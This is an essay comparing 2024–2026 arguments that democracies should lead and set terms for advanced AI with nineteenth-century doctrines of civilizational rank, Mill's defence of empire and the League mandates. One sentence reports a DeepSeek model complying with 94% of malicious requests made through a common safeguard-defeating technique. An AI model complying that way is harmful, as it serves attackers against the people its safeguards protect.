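# Democracy and Civilization as Grounds for Deciding for Other Nations in the Age of AI

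## The claim that democracies should control advanced AI

Since 2024 the heads of two leading American AI companies, and several writers on AI policy, have argued that democracies should build the most advanced AI first and set the rules under which other countries use it. They argue, mainly on political grounds, that a government that voters can remove and the law restrains is less likely to turn the technology on its neighbours or its own people. Nineteenth-century European liberals similarly held that "civilized" nations could decide for peoples lower on a scale of civilization. Almost nobody defends that argument today. Does the newer claim differ from it in principle, or does it only replace one ranking with another?

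Regime type is how a state is governed, above all whether voters can remove its rulers in free elections and whether the law binds those rulers. A democracy is a state with free, competitive elections; a liberal democracy also has courts, a free press and rights that limit what the winners can do. An autocracy is a state whose people cannot remove their rulers by free elections. Civilizational rank is a position on a supposed scale of peoples, which its believers explained by race, by stage of development or by institutions. Both have served as a warrant to decide for others, meaning a reason that would entitle one state, or a group of states, to settle matters that bind people who have no vote there. Because both definitions include institutions, the fact that today's authors write about elections and never about race does not settle whether the two warrants differ.

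### The proposals of 2024 to 2026

Two beliefs about AI explain why advocates of democratic control consider it urgent. The first is that a lead in AI would bring military dominance. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, made this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far more capable than the ablest humans) could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War, when the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. The second belief is that AI would remove a limit on tyranny. Dictators depend on police and soldiers, some of whom refuse orders. Aschenbrenner argued that a ruler who commanded obedient robots instead would no longer have to fear coups or popular rebellions.

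The best-known plan for democracies to control advanced AI came in October 2024 from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, since it can help either side and looks especially useful for propaganda and surveillance. He argued that democracies therefore needed enough of a lead to "set the terms" on which the technology arrives, both to avoid being overpowered and "to prevent human rights abuses within authoritarian countries".

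Amodei called the plan an "entente strategy", after the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research institute. Under the plan, a coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for AI chips, scales up quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and to the machines that make them. The resulting lead gives the coalition military superiority as a stick and a share in the benefits of AI as a carrot. It offers the carrot to more and more countries in exchange for their support for its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As the coalition grows, its worst adversaries become isolated, until they are better off accepting the same bargain and giving up the competition. He hoped that this might produce an "eternal 1991", a lasting version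 of the moment when liberal democracy seemed to have won the Cold War. The physicist Max Tegmark, who argued against the strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, noted there that other people privately call it "hegemony".

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, had drawn the same line that July in an article for the Washington Post. Ma (2024) reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'* that Altman described two futures, one in which the United States and its allies spread AI's benefits and one in which authoritarian states use it to entrench themselves, and added that "there is no third option". He wanted a US-led coalition that would protect its lead with better security, build far more data centres and power plants, and agree on export controls and rules for foreign investment. The coalition would also set up bodies to write global norms for AI, and he cited the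 organisation that coordinates internet domain names as a model. He complained to Axios (2024) that governments were not taking the matter seriously enough.

Altman's grounds are less clear than Amodei's. He treats democracy mostly as the cause of the American lead, writing that the political system had empowered companies and academics to innovate. When he said who must act, he named "the nations and technologists who have a lead". Being ahead is a different reason from being democratic, and the two would favor different countries if an autocracy took the lead.

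Aschenbrenner was blunter about power and more careful about justifying it. The United States, he wrote, must "use that lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". His model was the regime against the spread of nuclear weapons, which offered help with peaceful uses and ultimately rested on American military strength. But he denied that he feared dictators merely because "our values are better". He supported democracy because he did not know what the right values were, and so trusted in error correction, a political system's ability to notice and reverse its mistakes. This is a more modest justification than moral superiority, but a country can be good at correcting its mistakes at home without being the right one to enforce norms abroad. In another Situational Awareness chapter, *IV. The Project*, he forecast that Washington would take charge of AI development and that a coalition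 of democracies would form. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the forecasts in May 2026 and found that there was no coordinated democratic coalition and that export controls had loosened.

In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced OpenAI for Countries, an offer to help governments build data centres and to supply their citizens with a customised ChatGPT, "in coordination with the US government". Partner countries would invest in Stargate, the company's infrastructure project, and so in American leadership. The company's security principles for the programme include a broad coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI". OpenAI calls AI democratic when individuals choose how to work with and direct it, governments do not use it to amass control, and markets stay free. This definition does not mention elections, so an unelected government can be a partner. The first partner was the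 United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presents the deal as part of an initiative "rooted in democratic values".

Several of these people stand to gain from what they recommend. Amodei and Altman run companies that would sell to a democratic coalition and face less Chinese competition. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) described global expansion as one key to making OpenAI's investments pay off, and in his interview with Patel, Aschenbrenner talked about launching an AI hedge fund. These interests don't refute the argument, which people outside the companies also take seriously. *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, for example, describes a joint effort that a coalition of democratic countries, including the United States, would sponsor and oversee.

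Anthropic's version of the claim grew in scope over sixteen months. After the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Anthropic set out a defensive programme, asking that democratic societies lead in AI, that authoritarian states not use it for global military dominance, and that governments pay more attention to the chip supply chain. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, went much further in two directions.

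He first considered the danger within democracies. Among the actors he feared most, he ranked democracies with strong AI industries second, behind the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of the AI companies themselves. Safeguards against a coup or a police state depend partly on how many people would have to cooperate, and AI tools need very few operators. He concluded that democracies should have these tools, but "carefully and within limits", because the tools, like an immune system, can turn on the body they protect. He ruled out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely, and asked for heavy scrutiny of autonomous weapons.

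Second, he argued that democracies should act abroad, by refusing to sell the Chinese government chips, chip-making tools or data centres and by using their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He thought a coalition that achieved predominance could "contain them and limit their AI totalitarian abuses". He also raised, without quite adopting, the stronger view that powerful AI would make autocracy as unworkable as industrialisation made feudalism.

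Anthropic followed on 14 May with its own policy paper, *2028* (2026), which argued that the political systems that produce the most advanced AI will shape the rules and norms for its use, and concluded that "responsibility should rest with democratically elected governments". The paper aimed for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. It proposed that the United States promote American AI abroad, stop chip smuggling, close off the foreign data centres through which Chinese companies reach restricted chips, and deter distillation attacks, in which a laboratory uses fraudulent accounts to collect a rival's outputs and copy its abilities. The lead would give democracies time to write the rules and give the United States leverage over Beijing.

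Part of that case concerns laboratories' safety practices rather than elections. Anthropic argued that a close race pushes companies to skip safety tests, and that Chinese laboratories already test too little, since only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results as of the previous year. An American government centre found that one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common technique for defeating safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. The same objections would apply to a careless laboratory in a democracy, and a laboratory in an autocracy could overcome them by being careful.

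The fullest plan is Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), which proposes a global coalition whose members would share chips and chip-making equipment, deny them to adversaries, defend one another with AI, coordinate safety rules and spread the economic gains. Members "should have to reject" AI-powered repression and must adopt safeguards like those he recommends for the United States, including a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and limits on the government's use of bulk personal data. Democracies would join first. Countries that are "less naturally aligned" could follow if they met the standards, and ideally the whole world would join. If it did not, the coalition would be well placed to "contain and outcompete the regimes that remain committed to repression".

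Amodei promised that members under this plan would cooperate as sovereign states, each "retaining full authority over its own affairs". But the membership conditions deal with how a government polices its own citizens, which is clearly one of its own affairs. The promise can still be consistent with those conditions if it means that no common government will issue orders and that any state may decline to join. On that reading, it protects a state's right to refuse but does not limit the disadvantages of refusing. Amodei wants the coalition to make those disadvantages clear and to make staying outside "less and less attractive".

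### Five powers under one word

"Control" covers at least five different powers, and the authors move between them with little warning. Staying ahead means building the strongest systems and using them to defend oneself. Withholding means denying others one's own chips and models. Setting terms means giving others access only if they accept certain rules. Limiting other governments means restricting what they may do to their own people. Governing others means ruling them outright. None of these authors asks to govern anyone, so the comparison below omits that power.

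| Proposal | Staying ahead | Withholding | Setting terms | Limiting other governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner in Situational Awareness, June 2024 | Yes | Yes: research secrets and models | Yes: safety norms, by enforcement | No |
| Altman in Ma's report, July 2024 | Yes | Yes: export controls | Yes: global norms through new bodies | No |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Yes | Yes: chips and equipment | Yes: benefits in return for political support | Yes: preventing rights abuses |
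| Anthropic, February 2025 | Yes | Implied by supply-chain governance | No | No |
| OpenAI, May 2025 | Yes | Not mentioned | Weakly: partners invest in American infrastructure | Only in the definition of "democratic AI" |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Yes | Yes: chips, tools and data centres | Yes: an international taboo | Yes: containing autocracies and limiting their abuses |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Yes | Yes: chips and model access | Yes: democracies write rules and norms | As a hoped-for effect of the lead |
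| Amodei, June 2026 | Yes | Yes: denial to adversaries | Yes: standards for membership | Yes for members; containment for the rest |

Staying ahead in AI is the easiest power to defend, because every state claims it. A government may build what it can with its own resources and protect the people who live under it. China's government can say the same, so this argument doesn't depend on whether a state is a democracy. But Aschenbrenner expects a lead of a couple of years to be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent, and a state with that ability can dictate to others whether or not it meant to. At some point on the way to such a lead, the state is doing more than defending itself.

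Withholding chips is nearly as easy to justify, since a seller may normally refuse a sale. But buyers have few substitutes. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, will produce 4% as much computing power in 2026 as the American company Nvidia. Withholding also affects third countries. According to a press report that Anthropic relies on, the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Current law permits this because it covers the sale of chips and not remote access to them. If Washington closed that route, it would be deciding whom the data centres' operators may serve, although they do not vote in American elections. Withholding would then be a way of setting terms for them.

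Setting terms for other nations needs a justification because the people bound by the rules have no say over who writes them. A state that dislikes the conditions can stay out, but the more it would lose by doing so, the less its consent justifies them. If Amodei is right that a country three years behind would face its rival like medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War, then few governments could realistically refuse, and their agreement would be little evidence that they thought the rules fair. The coalition could impose conditions because it owns the chips, but that does not explain why it should be the one to choose them. Its proponents justify this by pointing out that its members are democracies.

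Limiting other governments even more clearly needs justification, because it restricts self-determination, a people's claim to settle its own political arrangements without outside rule. Part of the case for it is self-defence, on the view that a regime with automated repression at home will be dangerous abroad. But in January 2026 Amodei considered a world in which several powers hold comparable AI and none can conquer the others, and he still thought it important to prevent AI-enabled autocracy, for the sake of the populations who would never be able to overthrow it. This is a claim to act on behalf of foreigners, and it would hold even if outsiders were perfectly safe. It is a serious claim, since people under a surveillance state may have no other help. He observed that the Chinese people "have no voice in the actions of their government", which is a good reason to doubt that the government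 speaks for them, but they have not authorised a coalition of democracies to speak for them either.

Being a democracy is only one possible justification for deciding for other nations. Amodei also suggests that some uses of powerful AI, such as mass surveillance and mass propaganda, should in some cases count as crimes against humanity, and he wants democracies to accept hard limits at home first as a precedent. Such a prohibition applies to everyone, whatever their form of government, and doesn't require ranking states. The comparison with civilizational rank applies when an author goes further and says that only democracies should write the rules or judge other governments, because they are democracies.

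## How nineteenth-century writers ranked nations

Nineteenth-century writers disagreed about what their rankings of nations measured, and the rankings' resemblance to today's claim about democracies depends heavily on which measure they used. Some measured inborn worth, which has little in common with a ranking of governments because a people cannot change its ancestry. Others measured courts and laws, which a people can change, so they look much more like a list of democracies. The usual liberal view fell between these and held that all peoples pass through the same stages, with some further along. Writers mixed these claims freely, sometimes in one book, but each claim needs different evidence and permits different treatment of the peoples ranked lowest.

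### Rank by birth

Britain freed the slaves in its colonies in the 1830s and paid their owners twenty million pounds. Many of the freed people in the West Indies then grew their own food and would not cut sugar cane for the wages planters offered. The Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle attacked this in *Occasional Discourse on the Negro Question*, published in a London monthly in 1849. He proposed that the colonial state refuse land to any Black West Indian who would not work a set number of days in return, and he cited the labour the Dutch exacted in Java as a promising start. Black people, he wrote, had to serve "those that are born wiser than you, that are born lords of you". On this view, birth decides who commands, and neither schooling nor good law can change that.

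Carlyle also gave a reason that did not depend on birth. He argued that the islands belonged to whoever could get the best produce from them, and that the British would lose them in turn if a more capable people came along. By that rule, a strong people may take any land it could use better. Carlyle pretended that no one else shared his views, but in 1850 a commercial review in New Orleans reprinted the essay for its slaveholding readers and praised it warmly.

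The philosopher John Stuart Mill replied in the same London magazine with *The Negro Question* (1850), which accused Carlyle of "the vulgar error of imputing every difference which he finds among human beings" to inborn nature. Mill argued that two trees of the same stock may grow to different heights because of soil, climate or shade, and that people are open to far more outside influences than trees are. He added that the strong have nearly always used their strength to keep others weak. He thought nobody had yet settled whether inborn differences existed. He also argued that the fact that Africans had not advanced without outside help proved nothing, since hardly any people ever had. He believed, from the evidence of their sculptures, that the ancient Egyptians who taught the Greeks were Black.

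He then wrote that even if whites were born far more intelligent, it would be no less "monstrous" to conclude that they had a right to subdue Black people by force and load them with the hardships of life. If he was right, his argument counts against more than racism, because it implies that no kind of superiority gives a right to rule.

Yet Mill was an imperialist. He worked until 1858 for the East India Company, through which Britain governed much of India, and in 1859 he published a defence of British rule there. His opposition to Carlyle and his support for empire are consistent only if a low stage of civilization, unlike low intelligence, makes foreign rule good for the people under it. Mill wanted rulers to teach their subjects, whereas Carlyle wanted permanent servants whose labour would enrich others as well as themselves. Refuting the doctrine of inborn rank therefore did little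 to weaken the liberal case for empire.

### Rank by stage of development

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) holds that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. Mill excludes children from this principle, along with "backward" societies, which he compares to children. He says the principle of liberty applies only once people are "capable of being improved by free and equal discussion". Until then a despot may rule them, provided that he aims at their improvement and actually achieves it. This is paternalism, the overriding of people's choices on the ground that it is for their own good, applied to whole societies. The comparison with children implies that the incapacity is temporary and that the ruler, like a guardian, has duties that an owner would not.

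Mill drew the consequences for relations between states in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention*, an essay of the same year that appears in full in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XXI* (1984). It is a grave error, he wrote there, to suppose that the same rules of international morality hold between civilized nations as between civilized nations and "barbarians". He gave two main reasons:

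1. International morality depends on reciprocity, and barbarians "will not reciprocate". They cannot make the mental effort that keeping rules requires, and distant motives do not move them.
2. Barbarous nations have not passed the period in which foreign conquest is likely to benefit them. Independence helps an advanced people to develop, but it generally holds the others back. Mill asked whether Gaul and Spain would have been better off outside the Roman Empire.

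Mill concluded that "barbarians" have "no rights as a nation", except a right to treatment that will fit them to become one as soon as possible. He thought they keep their rights as individuals, because ordinary morality between human beings still binds a civilized government. In his view, a massacre would be as wrong in Algeria as in France, but annexing Algeria would not wrong the Algerians as a nation.

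The reciprocity argument is the weaker of the two. It is a factual claim for which Mill offered no evidence, and it is hard to reconcile with his reply to Carlyle, because a statement about what barbarian "minds" can manage comes close to the talk of inborn capacity that he had called vulgar. Britain had also been making treaties with Indian princes for generations. Mill's own example was Oude (now Awadh), a kingdom in northern India whose rulers had promised in a treaty to reform their administration and had ignored the promise for more than fifty years. His account of why they governed so badly weakens the example as support for his argument.

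Mill explained that Britain could not feel secure in India until it had destroyed the military power of the neighbouring states. It then lent their princes troops, which protected them from invasion and from their own subjects. Fear of invasion and revolt had been the only check on a despot. Without it the princes plundered their people or let bandits do so, and Britain was responsible for the misery its policy had caused. Mill therefore saw the annexation of Oude in 1856 as the overdue performance of "an imperative duty". The reasoning has some force, since a power that props up a tyrant is responsible for what he does. But by his own account, British power had largely caused the misrule that he used to justify British government, and he did not consider whether Britain could also have met its duty by withdrawing the troops.

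Mill's *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) supported the argument from benefit by explaining how foreign rule could improve a people. In some societies, he wrote, "a vigorous despotism is in itself the best mode of government" for teaching people what they lack for a higher civilization. In others, people have already learned to submit too well and have no source of improvement among themselves, so their hope of progress depends on a good despot. Mill thought native dynasties produced one only rarely and by accident, while a more civilized nation ought to be able to supply them continually, since its rulers would have more experience to draw on and no fear of being overthrown. He did not expect any nation to reach this ideal, but he called rulers who did not even aim at it "selfish usurpers", as guilty as any conqueror in history.

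Mill thus made the right to rule conditional, but he named no body that could find that the rulers had failed, no test of whether the people they ruled were ready to govern themselves, and no date for handing over power. He recognized that making the rulers answer to the British public would not solve this, since he thought that governing one country under responsibility to the people of another was itself despotism. Although his argument concerned civilization, the distinctions he drew between peoples closely matched their descent. He boasted that Britain's colonies "of European race" had full control of their internal affairs, and he described India as far from that condition. He could have replied that this reflected how far each people had advanced, but a reader in Calcutta might have wondered how anyone could tell whether it reflected civilization or descent.

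Scholars disagree about whether Mill approved of conquest undertaken to civilize, and his texts support both readings. The passage on Gaul and Spain treats conquest as a likely benefit to the conquered, which seems to give a motive for it. But in *On Liberty*, arguing against those who wanted to suppress polygamy among the Mormons, he wrote that he was "not aware that any community has a right to force another to be civilised". His account of British India also begins with security. In it, a civilized state subdues its troublesome neighbours and only afterwards acquires a duty to improve them. In *Considerations* he discusses how to govern dependencies well "if held at all".

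The narrower reading, that danger justifies the conquest and improvement justifies the rule that follows, seems to fit more of the evidence. It limits conquerors less than one might hope, because Mill also thought that a civilized government could not always stay on the defensive against barbarous neighbours and would sooner or later have to conquer them or break their spirit. An empire that may expand whenever its border is insecure does not need a civilizing motive to do so. Amodei's case for containing autocracies also combines the two reasons of danger and improvement.

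Mill also divided the world into free governments and despotisms, but drew much weaker conclusions from that division. In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention*, he held that no civilized nation could annex another without its people's consent, or impose institutions on it, whether for its own good or for the safety of its neighbours. He thought a free country should seldom even send troops to help rebels against a native tyrant, because people who have not fought for their liberty rarely keep it. He allowed a few exceptions. A free state could intervene in self-defence, and after winning a defensive war against a despot, it could refuse to make peace with a ruler who would remain a threat. It could also oppose a foreign army that came to crush a revolt, as Russia's did in Hungary in 1849. Mill predicted that a country that dared to oppose such armies would soon find itself "at the head of an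 alliance of free peoples", strong enough to defy any league of despots.

Mill's alliance of free peoples is his closest parallel to the coalition of democracies in today's proposals, and he wanted it to stop despots from intervening abroad. He thought foreign rule could be justified only over peoples at a low stage of civilization, so Britain's free institutions did not entitle it to rule Russians or Austrians.

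Mill did think, however, that a free people could be better trusted with power. He called the British "incomparably the most conscientious of all nations" in their public acts, and said that Britain understood liberty better than any other power. This is an early form of comparative moral reliability, a recurring claim in the modern debate that some states, though imperfect, can be trusted with power over others more than the rest can. His evidence was mostly that British opinion tended to condemn its government's annexations. In the same essay he complained that the British government was obstructing the Suez Canal, and that most of his countrymen had not thought about it.

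### The lawyers' standard of civilization

European states traded with China, Siam, Persia and the Ottoman Empire, signed treaties with them and stationed consuls there. International lawyers needed something more usable than a philosophy of progress to decide whether those four states had the same legal rights as Belgium. The tests they applied became known as the standard of civilization.

Linklater (2016), in *The 'Standard of Civilisation' in World Politics*, finds the classic formulation of that standard in an 1883 treatise by James Lorimer, a professor at Edinburgh. Lorimer sorted humanity into three classes and based the recognition that "civilized" states owed a people on its class.

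| Lorimer's class | Members in 1883 | Recognition owed |
|---|---|---|
| Civilized | The states of Europe, their colonies so far as people of European descent lived there, and the independent states of the Americas | Full political recognition |
| Barbarous | Turkey, Persia and the other separate states of Central Asia, China, Siam and Japan | Partial political recognition |
| Savage | Everyone else | Recognition as human beings only |

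In practice, partial recognition meant that European governments kept their own courts inside the partly recognised country. A British merchant accused of a crime in Shanghai was tried by a British court, not a Chinese one. Europeans justified this by objecting to Chinese punishments such as strangling and to the practice of holding a group responsible for one member's crime.

Lorimer did not set out a checklist. The political scientist Gerrit Gong reconstructed one in a book of 1984 from the practice of the period. In its most developed form the standard required that a state:

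1. guarantee basic rights (life, dignity, property, and freedom of travel, trade and religion), especially to foreigners;
2. have an organised bureaucracy that ran the state with some efficiency and could organise its defence;
3. keep to international law, including the laws of war, and maintain courts and published laws that gave justice to foreigners and natives alike;
4. maintain permanent channels for diplomacy;
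5. conform by and large to the accepted customs of "civilized" society, which condemned slavery and polygamy, for example.

Most of these requirements concern institutions, and any government with money and time can set up courts, ministries and embassies, whatever its people look like. The requirement about customs is vaguer, which let the judges hold marriage law or table manners against a state. John Westlake, another lawyer of the period, compared the family of nations to people who keep the rules of good breeding and avoid those who do not.

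Nothing on the list concerns elections. Lorimer put the Russian Empire in his top class although the tsar ruled without a parliament, and Simpson (2016) reports in *James Lorimer and the character of sovereigns* that Lorimer thought democracy "impossible" because inequality was God's work. But he classed communism and nihilism as forms of political "imbecility", and held that other states should stop recognising Russia if nihilists took power there. His standard could therefore exclude a European country for disorder or fanaticism in its government, but not for denying its people a vote.

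In principle, any state could meet the standard of civilization. Linklater finds that European governments expected some non-European peoples to qualify one day, though no more than a handful in the coming decades, and assumed that the decision was theirs alone. Lorimer wrote that if Japan kept up its rate of progress for another twenty years, the question of full recognition might arise. But he thought that giving the Turks the rights of civilization had been a bitter mistake, and that they possibly did not belong to the "progressive races" at all. Simpson detects "an undiluted racial element" in Lorimer that some of his Victorian contemporaries lacked. Lorimer left open whether race or stage of development had produced the classes into which he divided humanity, so his classification could imply that the Japanese would qualify later and that the Turks perhaps never would.

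The tests were also less definite than Gong's list makes them look. According to *The "standard of civilization" as an English school concept* (2014), nobody ever codified them, and in practice they followed whatever forms of government prevailed in Europe at the time, so they could change while a state was trying to meet them. Lai, in *Sovereignty and “Civilization”*, goes further and describes the language of civilization as so vague that it became "window dressing for power politics". If it were only that, a weak state could have gained nothing by reforming its laws, and Japan is the best test of whether this was so.

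### Japan passes the test

In 1858, with foreign warships off its coast, Japan signed treaties with the United States, the Netherlands, Russia, Britain and France. Foreigners in the treaty ports came under the courts of their own consuls, and Japan could no longer set its own import duties. It received no matching rights abroad, and the Japanese came to call these the unequal treaties.

The Japanese government that took power in 1868 soon learned that European powers gave little weight to its sovereignty. When it declared itself neutral in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, they refused to recognise its authority over its own territorial waters and foreign relations, according to *Japanese Neutrality in the Nineteenth Century*. The consular courts caused more lasting anger. In 1886 the British steamer *Normanton* sank off Japan. The captain and most of the crew escaped in boats, but all the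 Japanese passengers drowned. A British consular inquiry cleared the captain. After a public outcry, a consular court tried him and sentenced him to three months in prison.

Japan's leaders decided to meet the standard. Their translators had already started work on the main Western treatises of international law in the 1860s. The Iwakura mission, a large delegation of ministers and officials, toured the United States and Europe from 1871 to 1873, partly to prepare for revising the treaties. Linklater describes a dinner that the British foreign secretary gave for the mission in August 1872. A Swedish diplomat there found the delegates unusually cultured for "Easterners", and their decision to wear European clothes made a very good impression. The reformer Fukuzawa Yukichi argued in 1875 that Japan had to copy core features of Western states to stay independent; China was an example of what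 might happen if it did not.

Law reform helped end the consular courts in Japan. Advised by French and German jurists, the government introduced a modern criminal code in the early 1880s, a constitution in 1889 and a civil code in the 1890s. The constitution created an elected lower house, though only about one Japanese in a hundred could vote for it. In July 1894 Britain agreed to give up its courts once the new codes were in force. Other powers followed, and in the summer of 1899 foreigners in Japan came under Japanese judges, sixteen years after Lorimer guessed that it might take twenty. Japan gained full control over its tariffs in 1911.

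The timing is some evidence against the view that civilization was only a cover for power. Britain signed its treaty with Japan days before Japan went to war with China, so it was not rewarding the Japanese victory of 1895. But Britain had other motives, including the wish for a friendly power in East Asia as Russia expanded, and it is hard to say how much the legal codes would have helped a weaker country. Siam and China also reformed their laws, and they waited decades longer for similar terms.

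Japan also proved its standing by ranking others, which shows that even a standard open to all can lead nations that newly meet it to enforce it on those that don't. Linklater reads Japan's 1874 expedition to Taiwan as an attempt to show that it, too, could bring civilization to an "uncivilized" people. Japan took the island from China in 1895. Lai describes how Japanese political and intellectual leaders used international law as a weapon during and after the war with China, while China's rulers barely understood how much the language of civilization mattered.

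Japan was one of the five leading victors at the Paris peace conference in 1919. Its delegates proposed that the Covenant of the League of Nations, the new body for keeping the peace, promise equal treatment to the nationals of member states regardless of race. When that failed, they proposed a milder sentence for the preamble, endorsing the equality of nations and just treatment of their nationals. Eleven of the seventeen delegates present voted for it, but President Woodrow Wilson, who was chairing, ruled that such a serious matter required a unanimous vote, so the amendment failed. The fiercest opponent was William Hughes, the prime minister of Australia, which kept out Asian immigrants by law.

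By then Japan had met every institutional test and its judges could try Englishmen, but its people still could not settle in Australia. Europeans and their descendants had raised Japan's rank as a state but not the rank of the Japanese as a race, which suggests that they had been applying both scales all along. Japan's own record was no better. While it sought equality for Japanese that spring, its police and soldiers were killing Koreans who marched for independence from Japanese rule.

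### The "sacred trust of civilisation"

The peace conference wrote the idea of tutelage into international law. The victors had to decide what to do with the colonies and provinces of the defeated German and Ottoman empires. Article 22 of the Covenant described some of these territories as home to peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" in the modern world, and called their well-being and development "a sacred trust of civilisation". An "advanced" nation would govern each territory as a mandate on the League's behalf.

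The mandates came in three classes. Class A covered former Ottoman lands such as Iraq and Syria. The Covenant provisionally recognised their independence, subject to advice and assistance until they could manage alone. In class B, mostly in central Africa, the mandatory power governed directly, under conditions that included a ban on the slave trade. Class C covered South West Africa and the Pacific islands, which the mandatory could run as part of its own territory. Simpson sees the lingering influence of Lorimer's categories in this scheme, which graded peoples by development. Japan, whose equality clause the conference had just rejected, received a class C mandate over the islands north of the equator.

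The right to rule that Mill had made conditional was now under international supervision. Linklater notes that the trust was meant to restrain imperial rule after scandals such as the atrocities in the Belgian Congo, and to make it benefit the governed. Each mandatory power had to report every year to the League, where a commission of experts questioned its officials. In Mill's time, nobody outside Britain could demand this of its government in India. But the commission could not visit the territories or compel a government to change course, and inhabitants had to send petitions through the administration they were complaining about.

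The Covenant set no date for the end of a mandate and no test of readiness. For the Ottoman provinces, it required that the wishes of the inhabitants be a principal consideration in choosing the mandatory power. An American commission toured Syria in 1919 and found overwhelming opposition to French rule, but France received Syria anyway. The League itself ended only one mandate, Iraq's, in 1932. South Africa held on to South West Africa until 1990, although the United Nations General Assembly had declared in December 1960 that lack of preparation was no excuse for delaying independence.

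## The case that regime type is a different kind of ground

A defender of democratic leadership in AI can condemn the mandates and agree with the General Assembly that no people has to prove itself ready for independence. On this view, the empires' lawyers and philosophers asked how advanced a people was when they should have asked what happens to a ruler who abuses power. The answer differs between Norway and North Korea, and it would still differ if the two peoples were alike in every other way.

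Company leaders tend to state the reasoning briefly. Anthropic's *Policy* page does so in two sentences, which in effect claim that when governments answer to their people, "there are checks on how powerful technology gets used". At least three arguments could support that claim. They rely on different facts, so one may fail without undermining the others.

### Accountability

Accountability is the power of some people to demand reasons from rulers and to punish or remove them. The argument from it goes like this:

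1. Someone will soon hold AI powerful enough to dominate others, whatever anyone would prefer.
2. Rulers abuse power less when other people can expose them, take them to court and vote them out.
3. In a democracy, journalists, judges and voters can do these things to the government. In an autocracy, nobody outside the ruling group can.
4. So powerful AI is less dangerous in the hands of a democratic government than in those of an autocratic one.

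People who want an international halt to AI development reject the premise that someone will end up holding powerful AI. Amodei defends it by arguing that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". If he is wrong, it is too early to compare possible holders, because it may not be necessary for anyone to hold it.

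The rest of the argument depends on incentives and doesn't require democratic politicians to be better people. In *On the Theory of Democracy* (1987), an article for Der Spiegel, the Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper wrote that a government has a strong incentive to keep voters content if they can throw it out, and loses that incentive once it knows they cannot easily do so. Exposure and lawsuits also restrain officials between elections. For example, an official who expects a newspaper to print a memo will think harder about what it proposes.

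AI strengthens the comparison in one respect. If it replaces soldiers and police who might refuse orders, which Anthropic also thinks may happen, an autocracy loses one of its few checks on power, while a democracy still has courts, elections and a press.

But it does lose that check, and the remaining ones work best on a government made up of many people, some of whom will disclose what it does. Popper said that voters can dismiss ministers but can hardly hold bureaucrats accountable, and such officials would run most military and intelligence AI. Amodei warns that the law could also fall behind, since the American government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. Until recently nobody could have sorted through the recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and piece together the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new civil-liberties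 laws against this, or even a constitutional amendment. In June he proposed further safeguards, such as giving judges or a legal review panel an "off switch" over AI systems that might otherwise blindly follow orders, and giving anyone who faces legal action by the government access to AI as capable as the government's own.

Such proposals would be unnecessary if existing accountability already covered powerful AI. The argument is strong for a democracy that has adopted something like them, but much weaker for one that has only elections.

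### Error correction

Popper's own case for democracy was as much about mistakes as about abuse. He had made it at length in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) but thought few readers had understood it, so he tried again in The Economist with *From the archives* (Popper, 1988). Political thinkers from Plato to Marx, he wrote, had asked who should rule, and had answered with the best people, the workers, or the majority. He asked instead how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. The simplest solution, he argued, is to let a majority vote dismiss the government.

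Popper did not think that majorities are always, or even usually, right. He thought that people make mistakes under every constitution and that it is hard, perhaps impossible, to design one that prevents them. This was one of his strongest reasons to care about removing rulers and to stop looking for the right ones. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he wanted the citizens and institutions of an open society to have the critical spirit of natural science, and expected progress to come from open questioning.

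Applied to AI, the argument is:

1. Nobody knows enough to use powerful AI well from the start, so whoever leads will make serious mistakes.
2. Some of the mistakes could become permanent, above all if rulers use AI to make themselves impossible to remove.
3. Governments reverse more of their mistakes where people may criticise them openly and dismiss them peacefully.
4. So it is safer for such a society to be the one that makes the mistakes.

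The best-known evidence for the claim about reversing mistakes is the economist Amartya Sen's observation, in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), that no independent democracy with a fairly free press has had a substantial famine.

This argument is the furthest of the three from Mill's. Mill's good despot improved his subjects because he knew better than they did. Popper does not rely on a wise ruler, and he called the principle of legitimacy, by which rulers claim to govern for God or for the people, "vicious". Aschenbrenner similarly backs democracy because he does not know what the right values are. Someone can argue this way without claiming that Americans know what is good for Vietnam.

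The argument also restricts democracies more than the people who use it tend to mention. Popper held that no majority should have the power to abandon the rule of law that lets citizens dismiss a government. If voters approved an AI system that made their government practically irremovable, the state would stop being a democracy in his sense once the system started work, however many had voted for it.

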